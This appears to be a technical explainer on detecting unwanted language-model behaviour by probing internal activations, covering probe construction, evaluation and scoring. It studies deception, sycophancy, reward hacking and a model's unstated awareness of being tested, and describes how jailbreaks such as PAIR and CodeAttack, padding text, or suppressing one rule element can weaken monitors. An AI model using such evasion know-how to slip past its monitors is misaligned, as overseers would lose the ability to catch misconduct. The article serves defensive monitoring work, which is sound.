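# Detecting unwanted behaviour in language models from directions in their internal activations

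## How a language model's internal activations can be monitored

Activation monitoring checks a language model for unwanted behaviour by reading the numbers it computes internally, rather than only its input and output text. A monitor compares those numbers with a pattern learned from examples of the behaviour and flags strong matches. AI developers use these monitors mainly to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and have begun using them to detect cheating and deception by the models themselves.

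*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect cyber-offensive prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash by monitoring the model's internal activations. Suppose a user asks for a program that breaks into a company's mail server and copies itself to every machine it finds. As the model processes the request, before it writes any of its answer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. Code attached to one layer in the middle of the model copies these lists, and a small formula turns them into a single score. If the score is 3.1 and the operator has set the alarm at 2.0, the alarm goes off, and the system can withhold the answer or send the request for a closer check. A request for help patching the mail server might score −1.4, and the answer would appear as usual. The figures in this example are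 invented.

### Tokens, layers and dot products

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that has thousands of entries in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses a token's current vector x and information from earlier tokens to compute a correction r, and outputs x + r. This running total is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, what layer 10 adds can still be present at layer 31 unless a layer in between cancels it. The vector at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request, since the layers mix in information from earlier tokens.

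An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. To record it, an engineer attaches a hook, a few lines of code that run whenever the layer runs and copy its activations without changing them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights Meta lets anyone download.

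A direction is also a vector, with one entry for each entry of the activation. Monitors usually compare the two with a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For example, the direction (3, 0, 4) and the activation (2, 1, 1) have a dot product of 6 + 0 + 4 = 10. With the activation (1, 5, −1), the same direction gives 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, and the 5 has no effect because the direction has a zero in that position. A positive result means the two vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero means they are at right angles, and a negative result means they point in broadly opposite directions. Some monitors then divide by the length of one or both vectors. A linear probe, the simplest trained detector, is a dot product with a constant added. Training adjusts the direction and the constant so that harmful and harmless examples give results on different sides of zero.

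Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image model with additive layers like a language model's, their probes' error in naming the object fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found directions in language models for concepts such as honesty and morality, typically using between 5 and 128 examples, and built a lie detector that scored every token. By 2026, according to the developers' own accounts, the method had reached commercial systems. Google reported using probes in the public versions of Gemini. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* a system whose first stage is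 a probe, and they ran this system in the background on production traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer partway through, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring.

### The linear representation hypothesis

People who build monitors take as a working assumption the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in their activations. The idea comes from earlier work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. If there is a direction for "this is a request for help with a cyberattack", the dot product of the activations with that direction will measure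 how much of that feature is present.

The linear representation hypothesis is wrong as a claim about every feature. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are), and list counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, but it is little help to someone building a new monitor, since a direction for film-review sentiment in one model is little evidence of a direction for sabotage in another. Lee and colleagues argue that researchers can test the hypothesis only after they specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats it as a family of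 hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

How well a probe detects a feature can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish white pieces from black ones were right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. The information had been in the activations all along, in a slightly different form from the one first tested. So if a probe fails to find "deception", the reason may be how deception was labelled, or it may be that the model doesn't represent it.

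Even where a direction exists, it will not isolate its feature perfectly. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, and they can do this by using directions that are almost at right angles, as *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with each other. Suppose the directions for weapons advice and chemistry homework each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.1. An activation with 20 units of chemistry and no weapons advice then scores 2 on the weapons direction, enough to trigger an alarm set at 1.5.

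A probe can find a direction that the model does not use. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to an untrained image network with random weights, and the error in recognising handwritten digits still dropped from 8% to 2%. The probes could therefore read a digit's identity from a network that did nothing useful with it. Zou and colleagues tested whether this also happens in a trained language model, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, using directions for how pleasant a situation is. The direction from logistic regression, the standard way of training a linear probe, predicted the answers best of all the methods they tried, but strengthening or suppressing it barely changed the model's output. The difference between the averages of the two classes did better across their tests as a whole.

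A direction that only correlates with a behaviour is less of a problem for monitoring than for steering, because a monitor needs only a correlation that holds in the traffic where it runs. The monitor can fail if the direction tracks something that merely accompanied the behaviour in the examples. Zou and colleagues reported a likely case in which their immorality indicator activated on the words "use the gun" in benign outputs. They suspected that the phrase triggered the indicator because it is strongly associated with immoral acts, and warned that the indicator might not track intent.

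### Prompts, answers and conduct

Monitors look for different things, and each calls for its own ground truth, meaning the correct labels used to train and test the monitor.

Harmful content in the prompt is the easiest to label, because a person or another language model can usually decide from the text whether a request seeks help with something dangerous. The hard cases are harmless requests that look similar. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse partly because attackers' prompts closely resemble those of people doing ordinary work to defend their networks. McKenzie and colleagues, who wanted to flag any interaction with a potential for serious harm, had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, discarded texts rated 4 to 7 or with low confidence, and checked some of the labels by hand. This gives clean labels but removes the borderline cases that a monitor would have to score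 in live use, so the measured accuracy is probably higher than it would be there.

A harmful prompt does not always lead to a harmful answer, because the model may refuse. To detect harm in the answer, the labeller has to judge what the model supplied in light of the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a riddle in which "winter's breath" stands for hydrochloric acid, where the answer reads like poetry to anyone who hasn't seen the question. They therefore label the whole exchange as harmful or not. When they tested their defences against people trying to break them, they used a stricter standard and counted an answer as harmful only if it scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer on a rubric of specific details.

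Deception by the model itself is harder to label, because the text may not show whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids saying false things, and honest if it says what it believes, so a collection of false answers can be used to label errors but not lies. To get examples of lying, they instructed the model to be honest or dishonest. The resulting direction separated new examples of the same kind with over 90% accuracy. Because the model was told to lie, the direction might partly reflect the instruction. The evidence that it also works when a model has only an incentive to lie is a handful of transcripts.

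Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes for reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task by a route its designers did not intend. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has an interest in the result. A log can record what an agent did, but someone who knows the purpose of the task still has to decide whether it was cheating. There are no examples to label for misconduct that nobody has yet seen. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes catch unknown kinds of misconduct, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

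### Why not just read the text?

Classifiers that read text work well, but the best are language models, which are expensive to run. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. A probe needs only activations that the first model has already computed to answer. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes use about a million times less computation than medium-sized language models that detect high-stakes interactions about as well.

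Activations may carry information that the text lacks. Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6, which The Decoder covered in *AI safety tests have a new problem*, provides some support for this. The auditors used a tool that translates activations into English sentences. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations suggested more than 5% of the time that the model was aware of being tested, but in most of those evaluations its written reasoning hardly ever mentioned this. The translations are produced by a trained model and could be wrong. The tool is also quite different from a single behaviour direction, so the audit supports reading activations in general more than it supports any particular monitor.

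A more practical argument for probes, which does not depend on hidden thoughts, is that probes and text classifiers may miss different cases, so it makes sense to run both. *Activation Monitoring* finds that their mistakes are uncorrelated. McKenzie and colleagues got better results by averaging the two kinds of score, even when the text classifier was the weaker of the two.

Only someone who runs the model's weights can monitor its activations, whether that is the developer or anyone with enough hardware who downloads an open model such as Llama. A customer who uses a closed model through an API, a service that takes in text and sends text back, cannot attach a hook to the model's layers. They could feed the same conversation to an open model and read its activations instead, which might work for detecting harmful content. However, this would lose most of the cost advantage and provide no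 direct evidence of whether the closed model was deceiving anyone.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose the monitor flags 43 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful requests it flags, is 43%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags, is 1%. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise both rates but never lowers them, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

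AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most high-stakes cases when few false alarms are allowed. McKenzie and colleagues' chosen probe averaged more than 0.95 on the datasets they used for development, but at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the text classifiers they tried could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. A probe could instead serve as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger check. It could then run at a false positive rate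 of 20–40%, where it catches far more.

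## Collecting examples and computing a behaviour direction

To compute a behaviour direction, the developer collects texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't, runs both sets through the model, records the activations, and finds a vector along which the two sets of activations differ. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, followed this procedure for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model with 32 layers.

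### Choosing the examples

The developer has to define the behaviour first, because the definition determines which examples show the behaviour and which don't. Bajwa and Poesio count a reply as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim. In one example, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and asks where the assistant believes it is. Answering "Germany" would be sycophantic, and answering "Kyrgyzstan" would be candid. If the user had named the right country, agreeing would have been candid.

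These genuine agreements are hard negatives, and they make up 29% of the candid examples. Without them, a direction that tracked only agreement would separate the classes perfectly. But under this definition every sycophantic reply is false and every candid reply is true, so a direction that tracked false statements would also separate the classes, even though it would respond to falsehoods when the user had said nothing to agree with. A developer could prevent this by adding replies that contradict a professor who is right. Bajwa and Poesio also did not measure how well their probes separate sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement alone, and they warn that their scores may partly reflect replies repeating the user's words.

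For deception they used matched pairs, which are examples as alike as possible except for the behaviour. They took 306 true facts and presented each one twice as the assistant's answer, once after an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once after an instruction describing it as deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each answer so that it could still end in a truth or a lie. Since the assistant's words are identical within a pair, the topic and length of the sentence cancel when the developer subtracts one average from the other. Any other differences caused by the instruction remain, so the direction may partly reflect the instruction, as with Zou and colleagues' honesty direction.

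The high-stakes pairs are less closely matched. GPT-4o wrote them, and in one pair, one user wants help designing a park and the other wants help judging whether a dam will fail. The dam message also sounds more urgent, so a direction could reflect tone instead of stakes.

The source of the text also matters. In the deception and sycophancy sets, the assistant's lines came from fixed statements and templates. This takes little effort and gives exact control over the wording, but the monitored model only processed those lines and did not generate them. That is not a problem for a monitor of prompts, since users also write the prompts in live traffic. A monitor of answers, however, has to work on text that the model is generating, and the direction found when a model processes a lie may not match the direction when it generates one.

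Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed some of their directions from the model's own continuations. To get harmful answers to requests that the model normally refuses, they removed a direction associated with refusal from its activations, so these answers came from an altered model. Logs of real misconduct would be closer to live use, but they yield few examples of rare behaviour, and someone has to label each one.

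### Recording the activations

The developer stores activations only at the tokens where the behaviour should appear. To detect high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio used all the words of the message, because stakes depend on the whole situation. For deception and sycophancy, they used only the assistant's reply. In one deception example, this left 7 of the 56 tokens. It also excluded the opening instruction, where the word "deceptive" would have revealed the label.

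They also dropped the formatting tokens that mark the beginning and end of each turn. These tokens made up 53% of a high-stakes training example and were the same in both classes, so keeping them would only have diluted the average.

The next step is to reduce each example to a single vector h. The simplest choices are the activation at the last selected token and the average activation over all the selected tokens. Averaging can obscure a difference that is limited to one word. The sycophantic and candid replies about Bishkek use the same template and differ only in the name of the country, near the end, so the last token is the better choice for them.

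### Four ways to compute the direction

Write μ₁ for the average activation of the examples with the behaviour and μ₀ for the average of those without it. The difference in means is

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Subtracting one class's average from the other's takes no training and has no settings to tune. Averages are also fairly stable, so a few hundred examples can be enough. Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, come from the same kind of subtraction. The drawback is that the direction uses only the centres of the two classes, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes, and ignores how widely the examples scatter around them. If harmful requests are slightly longer on average, but length varies enormously within both classes, length will add much more noise than information to the score.

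Linear discriminant analysis corrects for the scatter. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the activation varies within a class and how the entries vary together. Then

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the entries vary independently, this divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance. When both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*

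The difficulty is estimating Σ. For an activation with 4,096 entries it is a table of nearly 17 million numbers, and if there are fewer examples than entries it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to every variance:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A very large λ gives nearly the same direction as the difference in means. A small λ leaves the estimated covariance, which may be mostly noise, almost unchanged.

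Logistic regression fits the direction to the individual examples. It models the probability of the behaviour as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts w and the constant b to minimise

−∑[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (c/2)‖w‖²

where y is 1 for examples with the behaviour and 0 for the rest. The last term penalises long vectors, and c sets how strongly. The method needs no assumption about bell-shaped distributions, but the penalty matters a great deal. With fewer examples than entries, some direction will usually separate the training examples perfectly even if someone assigned the labels at random, so perfect training accuracy means nothing. As the penalty shrinks, the solution approaches the direction with the widest gap between the closest examples of the two classes. A few odd or mislabelled examples can then swing it. Bajwa and Poesio rescaled every entry to have variance 1 and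 used a penalty of 10, following an earlier study of deception.

The fourth method starts from matched pairs. For each pair i, take the difference dᵢ between the activation with the behaviour and the one without it, and find the unit vector v that maximises

∑(v·dᵢ)²

The developer can use the first principal component of the paired differences, which is the axis along which pairs differ most. Zou and colleagues used a version of this method. It finds the behaviour if that is the main thing that differs within pairs, but otherwise it may find the subject or the tone. A direction v and its opposite −v fit equally well, so the developer needs the labels to decide which one stands for the behaviour. Standard software subtracts the average difference before computing the component. Unless the developer has shuffled the order within pairs, this step removes the difference the method is supposed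 to find.

### A worked example

In a simple example, activations have only two entries, and the class averages differ by (2, 2). Within each class, the first entry has variance 1, the second has variance 9, and the two are uncorrelated.

With the difference in means as the direction, the average scores of the two classes are 2×2 + 2×2 = 8 apart. Within each class, the score has a variance of 2²×1 + 2²×9 = 40 and a standard deviation of 6.32, so the averages are 8/6.32 = 1.26 standard deviations apart. For normally distributed scores, the AUROC is Φ(1.26/√2), or about 0.81, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

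The discriminant direction divides each entry by its variance, which gives (2/1, 2/9), or about (2, 0.22). The gap between the average scores falls to 4.44, but the variance also falls to 4.44, so the standard deviation is 2.11 and the separation is 4.44/2.11 = 2.11. The AUROC rises to about 0.93.

| Direction | How it arises | Separation in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Difference in means | 1.26 | 0.81 |
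| (2, 0.86) | Discriminant with λ = 5 | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| (2, 0.22) | Discriminant with the exact covariance | 2.11 | 0.93 |
| (0.24, 1) | Principal component of randomly paired examples | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The difference in means and the exact discriminant are 39 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.78). Using only the first entry of the activation would give a separation of 2.00, which is better than the difference in means gives here. The principal component does worst because random pairing leaves all the scatter in the differences, and the scatter is greatest along the second entry. If perfect matching had cancelled the scatter, every pair would differ by (2, 2), and the principal component would point the same way as the difference in means.

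The discriminant has an advantage in this example because it is computed from the true variances. Logistic regression would find the same direction given enough data, but with only a few dozen examples and activations with thousands of entries, the difference in means could easily work best.

### How far the methods agree in real models

In real models the gap can be wider than 39 degrees. Sadeghi and Becker computed directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using answers to trivia-style questions and restaurant-style reviews from public datasets. Of the values of λ they tried, those close to the average variance within a class gave the best detectors. These had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples from the same datasets, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means.

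The cosine similarity between the difference in means and the direction at the probe end of their range was 0.25 to 0.46, which corresponds to angles of 63 to 76 degrees. The directions differ substantially but are clearly related, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The comparison covers only two concepts, neither of them misconduct, and the truthfulness directions were never tested on a different dataset.

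Steering (adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does) worked better with directions closer to the difference in means. This may explain why that method is so common in research even though it is often the weaker detector. A developer who takes a direction from a steering study should check how well it detects the behaviour before using it in a monitor.

A forum post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, proposes a quick test of how much scatter affects a mean difference. The test removes the axis along which examples vary most within a class, recomputes the direction, and measures the cosine similarity between the old and new directions. In the worked example, this would delete the second entry and give a cosine of 0.71. The post reports cosines of 1.00 for sycophancy in Llama-3, at least 0.92 for refusal in the same model, 0.54 at one layer of Gemma-2, and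 0.12 at one layer of Mistral. These results are informal and come from single layers, but they vary enough that a developer should run the test on their own model instead of assuming that the scatter is harmless.

### Choosing the layer

The developer usually computes a direction at every layer and compares the directions on examples not used to fit them. Bajwa and Poesio divided the training examples into five parts, fitted a difference-in-means direction on four, measured its AUROC on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. They kept both members of a pair in the same part, because splitting pairs would put near-copies of training examples in the test set and make the scores too high.

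They then took the earliest layer with the highest average score. This was layer 12 for deception (AUROC 1.000), layer 20 for high stakes (0.949) and layer 19 for sycophancy (0.940). They suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers because an entire situation takes more layers to represent than a change of persona. This is a guess, since it rests on only three behaviours and three quite different datasets.

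The exact layer may not matter much. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths in each of their models and found that, from three eighths of the way up the model, the AUROC for any one concept varied by at most 0.04. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.886 at layer 4, 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28, counting layers from 0. A layer near the middle is a reasonable default, and some monitors use several layers at once.

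The layer that scores best on data like the training set may not work best in use. In the deception experiment, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so the test gave almost no reason to prefer one over another. A harder dataset of a different kind would be more useful for choosing. The developer then needs a third dataset to report results on, because the chosen layer's score on the data used to select it is partly due to luck.

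### Detection results for five directions

Bajwa and Poesio compared five probes for each behaviour. Two used the difference in means and two used logistic regression. In each pair, one probe used the last token and the other used an average over tokens. The fifth combined logistic regression with attention, so training also set how much weight each token received.

On new examples built like the training data, AUROCs ranged from 0.885 to 1.000. The researchers then tested on examples less like the training data. For deception, they used 742 role-play answers by characters with a reason to lie, and for high stakes, 2,984 conversations between people and an assistant. For sycophancy, they kept the professor template but changed the subject to arithmetic. The table gives the AUROC on these sets, with recall at a 1% false positive rate in brackets.

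| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, last token | 0.669 (1.1%) | 0.687 (2.5%) | 0.879 (20.0%) |
| Difference in means, average | 0.654 (1.6%) | 0.737 (2.3%) | 0.802 (1.8%) |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.554 (1.1%) | 0.686 (5.5%) | 0.847 (5.2%) |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.706 (7.8%) | 0.774 (5.1%) | 0.825 (4.6%) |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.657 (4.9%) | 0.755 (7.3%) | 0.861 (5.0%) |

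Logistic regression over all tokens works best for deception and high stakes, while the plain difference in means at the last token works best for sycophancy, where the replies differ near the end. Several of the differences between methods are within the margin of error. Performance drops much more from familiar to unfamiliar data, by about 0.3 for the best deception probe, so a developer with limited time would probably gain more from improving the examples than the formula. At a 1% false positive rate, none of the fifteen probes detects more than a fifth of the cases.

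The deception probes did far better on a second test set of 27 matched pairs, and the best probe scored 0.992. In each pair, the assistant's answer was the same and only the background information made it honest or deceptive. The training pairs have this same structure, while in the role-play set the answers differ. A good score on the matched pairs may therefore show little more than that the probe handles this structure.

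Earlier studies of 70-billion-parameter models reported scores of 0.964 on the role-play set and about 0.96 on the conversations. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most likely reason their own scores were lower, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When McKenzie and colleagues ran the same probe on models of different sizes, the score rose only from 0.887 at 8 billion parameters to 0.916 at 70 billion. Differences in training data, choice of layer or treatment of formatting tokens could account for some of the remaining gap.

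### Refusal and harmfulness

A direction that separates its examples well may still represent something other than its label. Refusal is the best-studied case. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, at the last token before the model begins its answer. Removing this direction from the model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

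So the direction controls refusal. But the examples also differed in harmfulness, and later work often used the direction to measure how harmful a request appears to the model. Ordinary examples can't show whether the direction represents refusal or harmfulness, because a well-trained model refuses almost every plainly harmful request and answers almost every harmless one.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of each request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the end of the request, the activations mostly resembled those for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. After the formatting tokens, they mostly resembled those for other requests that the model handled the same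 way, by answering or refusing. A mean difference taken at the end of the request is therefore closer to a direction for harmfulness, and one taken after the formatting tokens is closer to a direction for refusal. In Llama-2-7B, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1.

They also tested how adding each direction changes the model's answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction shifted Qwen2-7B's answer from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is better evidence than the low cosine that the directions represent different things, because two directions can differ for uninteresting reasons, such as being measured at different tokens.

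A monitor that uses a refusal direction will tend to miss successful jailbreaks, which is when the operator most needs it, because the model complies and the score is likely to be low. The score is high when the model is about to refuse, but an alarm adds little then. The monitor will also raise false alarms on harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard on harmfulness instead. It flags a request if the activation at the end of the request is closer, across the layers as a whole, to the average for 100 harmful examples than to the average for 100 harmless ones. They tested it on three models, using persuasively reworded requests that had got past each model. Latent Guard caught 42%, 65% and 75% of these, while Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, caught between 0% and 18%. When requests were instead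 placed in a prepared jailbreak template, Latent Guard caught all of them on two models but only 54% on Qwen2-7B, where Llama Guard 3 caught 91%. Latent Guard also wrongly flagged between 0% and 22% of the harmless requests that the models had refused. Those requests are unusually difficult, but a false alarm rate near 22% would still be too high to justify blocking users on this score alone.

Jailbreaks can also weaken the harmfulness signal in the prompt's activations. Chua and colleagues examined successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27. DAN, which asks the model to play a character without rules, lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. PAIR, which rewrites the request until it works, lowered the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, lowered both. A monitor that measures harmfulness only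 in the prompt would probably miss the PAIR and CodeAttack cases.

The signal returned while the model was writing its answer. The DAN and PAIR cases then clustered with ordinary harmful answers, and the CodeAttack cases fell between those and the harmless ones. This is a good reason to monitor the answer as well as the prompt. But the reported separation may overstate the separation possible in live monitoring, because Chua and colleagues measured each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, and that token can't be identified in advance.

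The choice of layer also affects what the direction represents. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in layers 20 to 28. A developer who picked layer 12 because of its high AUROC on ordinary requests could get a mixture of the two without the test results showing it. The remedy is to include examples of all four combinations (harmful or harmless, refused or answered) and check that the score follows harmfulness in each.

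Neither study rules out every alternative explanation. Both took harmful requests from collections made for safety testing and harmless ones from general instruction or chat datasets, so the two sets also differ in subject and style. The question test makes it unlikely that Zhao and colleagues' direction reflects only style, but the direction probably still reflects some of the difference in style.

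### Features and rules in place of one broad direction

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A single direction for "harmful" therefore averages over several categories and may fit none of them well. One can instead train a separate probe for each category, or break the activations into smaller parts before looking for the behaviour.

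A sparse autoencoder does this without labels. It is a second neural network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The vectors d are the dictionary and c is a constant vector. The numbers f, called features, measure how much of each direction is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps almost all features at zero for any given token. There may be tens of thousands of features, with only a few dozen active at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it. A monitor can track one feature or use many as inputs to a probe.

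With this method, a person can inspect what the monitor responds to. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in a narrow field. They found a feature for a "toxic persona" that was more active in those versions. They didn't have to collect examples of that persona beforehand, which helps when a developer doesn't know what to look for.

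The case for using sparse autoencoder features is weaker when labelled examples of the behaviour already exist. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on these features with ordinary probes across more than a hundred classification tasks and found no consistent advantage. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of probe in their study of deception in Llama-3.3-70B, and logistic regression on the plain activations did best. This isn't very surprising, since the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly and the probe can't use what is lost. The names given to features can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which features for harmfulness often responded to dangerous trigger words in the prompt.

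Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, has nonetheless used such features in a detector, developed with Goodfire, that finds personal data in users' messages. Personal data is a favourable case because, unlike deception, a name or telephone number occupies particular tokens and is fairly easy to define.

*GAVEL* (2026) still uses labelled examples, but for narrower concepts. It detects small components of behaviour, which it calls cognitive elements, and combines them with logical rules. A hypothetical rule for scams might require the text to impersonate an official, create time pressure and ask for a payment. A bank's genuine reminder about an overdue bill would contain the last two elements but not the first, so the rule would not flag it. To cover a new kind of scam, an operator could write another rule from existing elements instead of collecting a new dataset. *GAVEL* reports better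 precision and flexibility than broad misuse detectors, and proposes that developers share elements and rules.

Requiring several elements at once reduces false alarms but also means missing more real cases. Suppose each of three detectors has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. The combined rule would flag about 0.01% of harmless texts and 73% of harmful ones. In practice the errors would probably be correlated, because the detectors read the same activations, so the false positive rate would be higher. The elements may also appear many messages apart, and *GAVEL* leaves better tracking over long conversations to future work. It also doesn't establish how well the rules would work against an attacker who knows them and needs to suppress only one element.

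## Scoring an activation: cosine similarity, projection and probe output

Given a direction v, a monitor uses a formula to turn each new activation h into one number. The three common formulas all start with the dot product of h and v, but differ in how they treat the vectors' lengths. The length of h, written |h|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

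cosine = h·v / (|h||v|)

It lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors. Scalar projection divides by the length of the direction alone:

projection = h·v / |v|

This is how far h extends along v, and it has no upper limit. A linear probe uses a trained weight vector w and a constant b:

output = w·h + b

If w points the same way as v, projection and probe output rank all cases identically. Then w = kv for some positive number k, and the output is k|v| times the projection, plus b, so it always rises with the projection. The AUROC is therefore the same, and any threshold on one score converts into a threshold on the other. With v = (1, 0), w = (2, 0) and b = −7, for example, the output crosses zero where the projection is 3.5. Logistic regression then maps the output into the range from 0 to 1, which doesn't change the order either. Bajwa and Poesio score both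 the difference in means and logistic regression by projection, so they are comparing only the directions the two methods find.

Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length, |h|, which varies from token to token. The two scores rank cases the same way only if the activations have similar lengths.

### Where cosine and projection disagree

Take the direction v = (1, 0) and two activations of different lengths.

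| Activation | Length | Projection | Cosine | Cosine above 0.5? | Projection above 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| (5, 12) | 13 | 5 | 0.38 | No | Yes |

A cosine threshold of 0.5 flags only the first activation, and a projection threshold of 4 flags only the second. The cosine threshold is equivalent to a projection threshold of half the activation's length, so an activation of length 5 needs a projection above 2.5 to be flagged, and one of length 13 needs a projection above 6.5.

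Projection and cosine similarity can rank two activations with positive projections in opposite orders only if the ratio of their lengths is greater than the ratio of their projections. Here the lengths differ by a factor of 2.6 and the projections by a factor of 1.67. If the longest activation were only 10% longer than the shortest, the two scores could disagree only about cases whose projections were within 10% of each other. A developer can therefore learn how much the choice of score matters by measuring the lengths of the activations that the monitor will score.

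The right score depends on why the lengths differ. Suppose the first entry measures a request for weapons advice and the second measures everything else in the text. Then (5, 12) contains more of the unwanted behaviour than (3, 4), and its cosine is lower only because it also contains more of everything else, so projection is the better score in this case. An attacker might lower the cosine on purpose by surrounding a request with unrelated material.

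An activation can have a larger projection simply because it is longer. The activation (6, 8) is double (3, 4), so it has twice the projection but the same cosine similarity. If the extra length comes from something irrelevant, such as the token's position in the text, the larger projection could cause a false alarm, and cosine similarity would be the better choice.

### A shared offset

Activations in real models usually share a large common component, which affects cosine similarity much more than projection. For example, if the behaviour direction is v = (1, 0), the activations (1, 10) and (−1, 10) are opposite along v, but their cosines are only +0.10 and −0.10 because the shared 10 makes up almost all of their length. Subtracting their mean, (0, 10), leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose cosines are +1 and −1. The projections are +1 and −1 both before and after the subtraction.

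The sign of a cosine can also mislead. If the shared offset is (5, 10) instead, the activations become (6, 10) and (4, 10), with cosines of 0.51 and 0.37. A developer who set the threshold at zero, because a cosine of zero means a right angle, would flag both activations.

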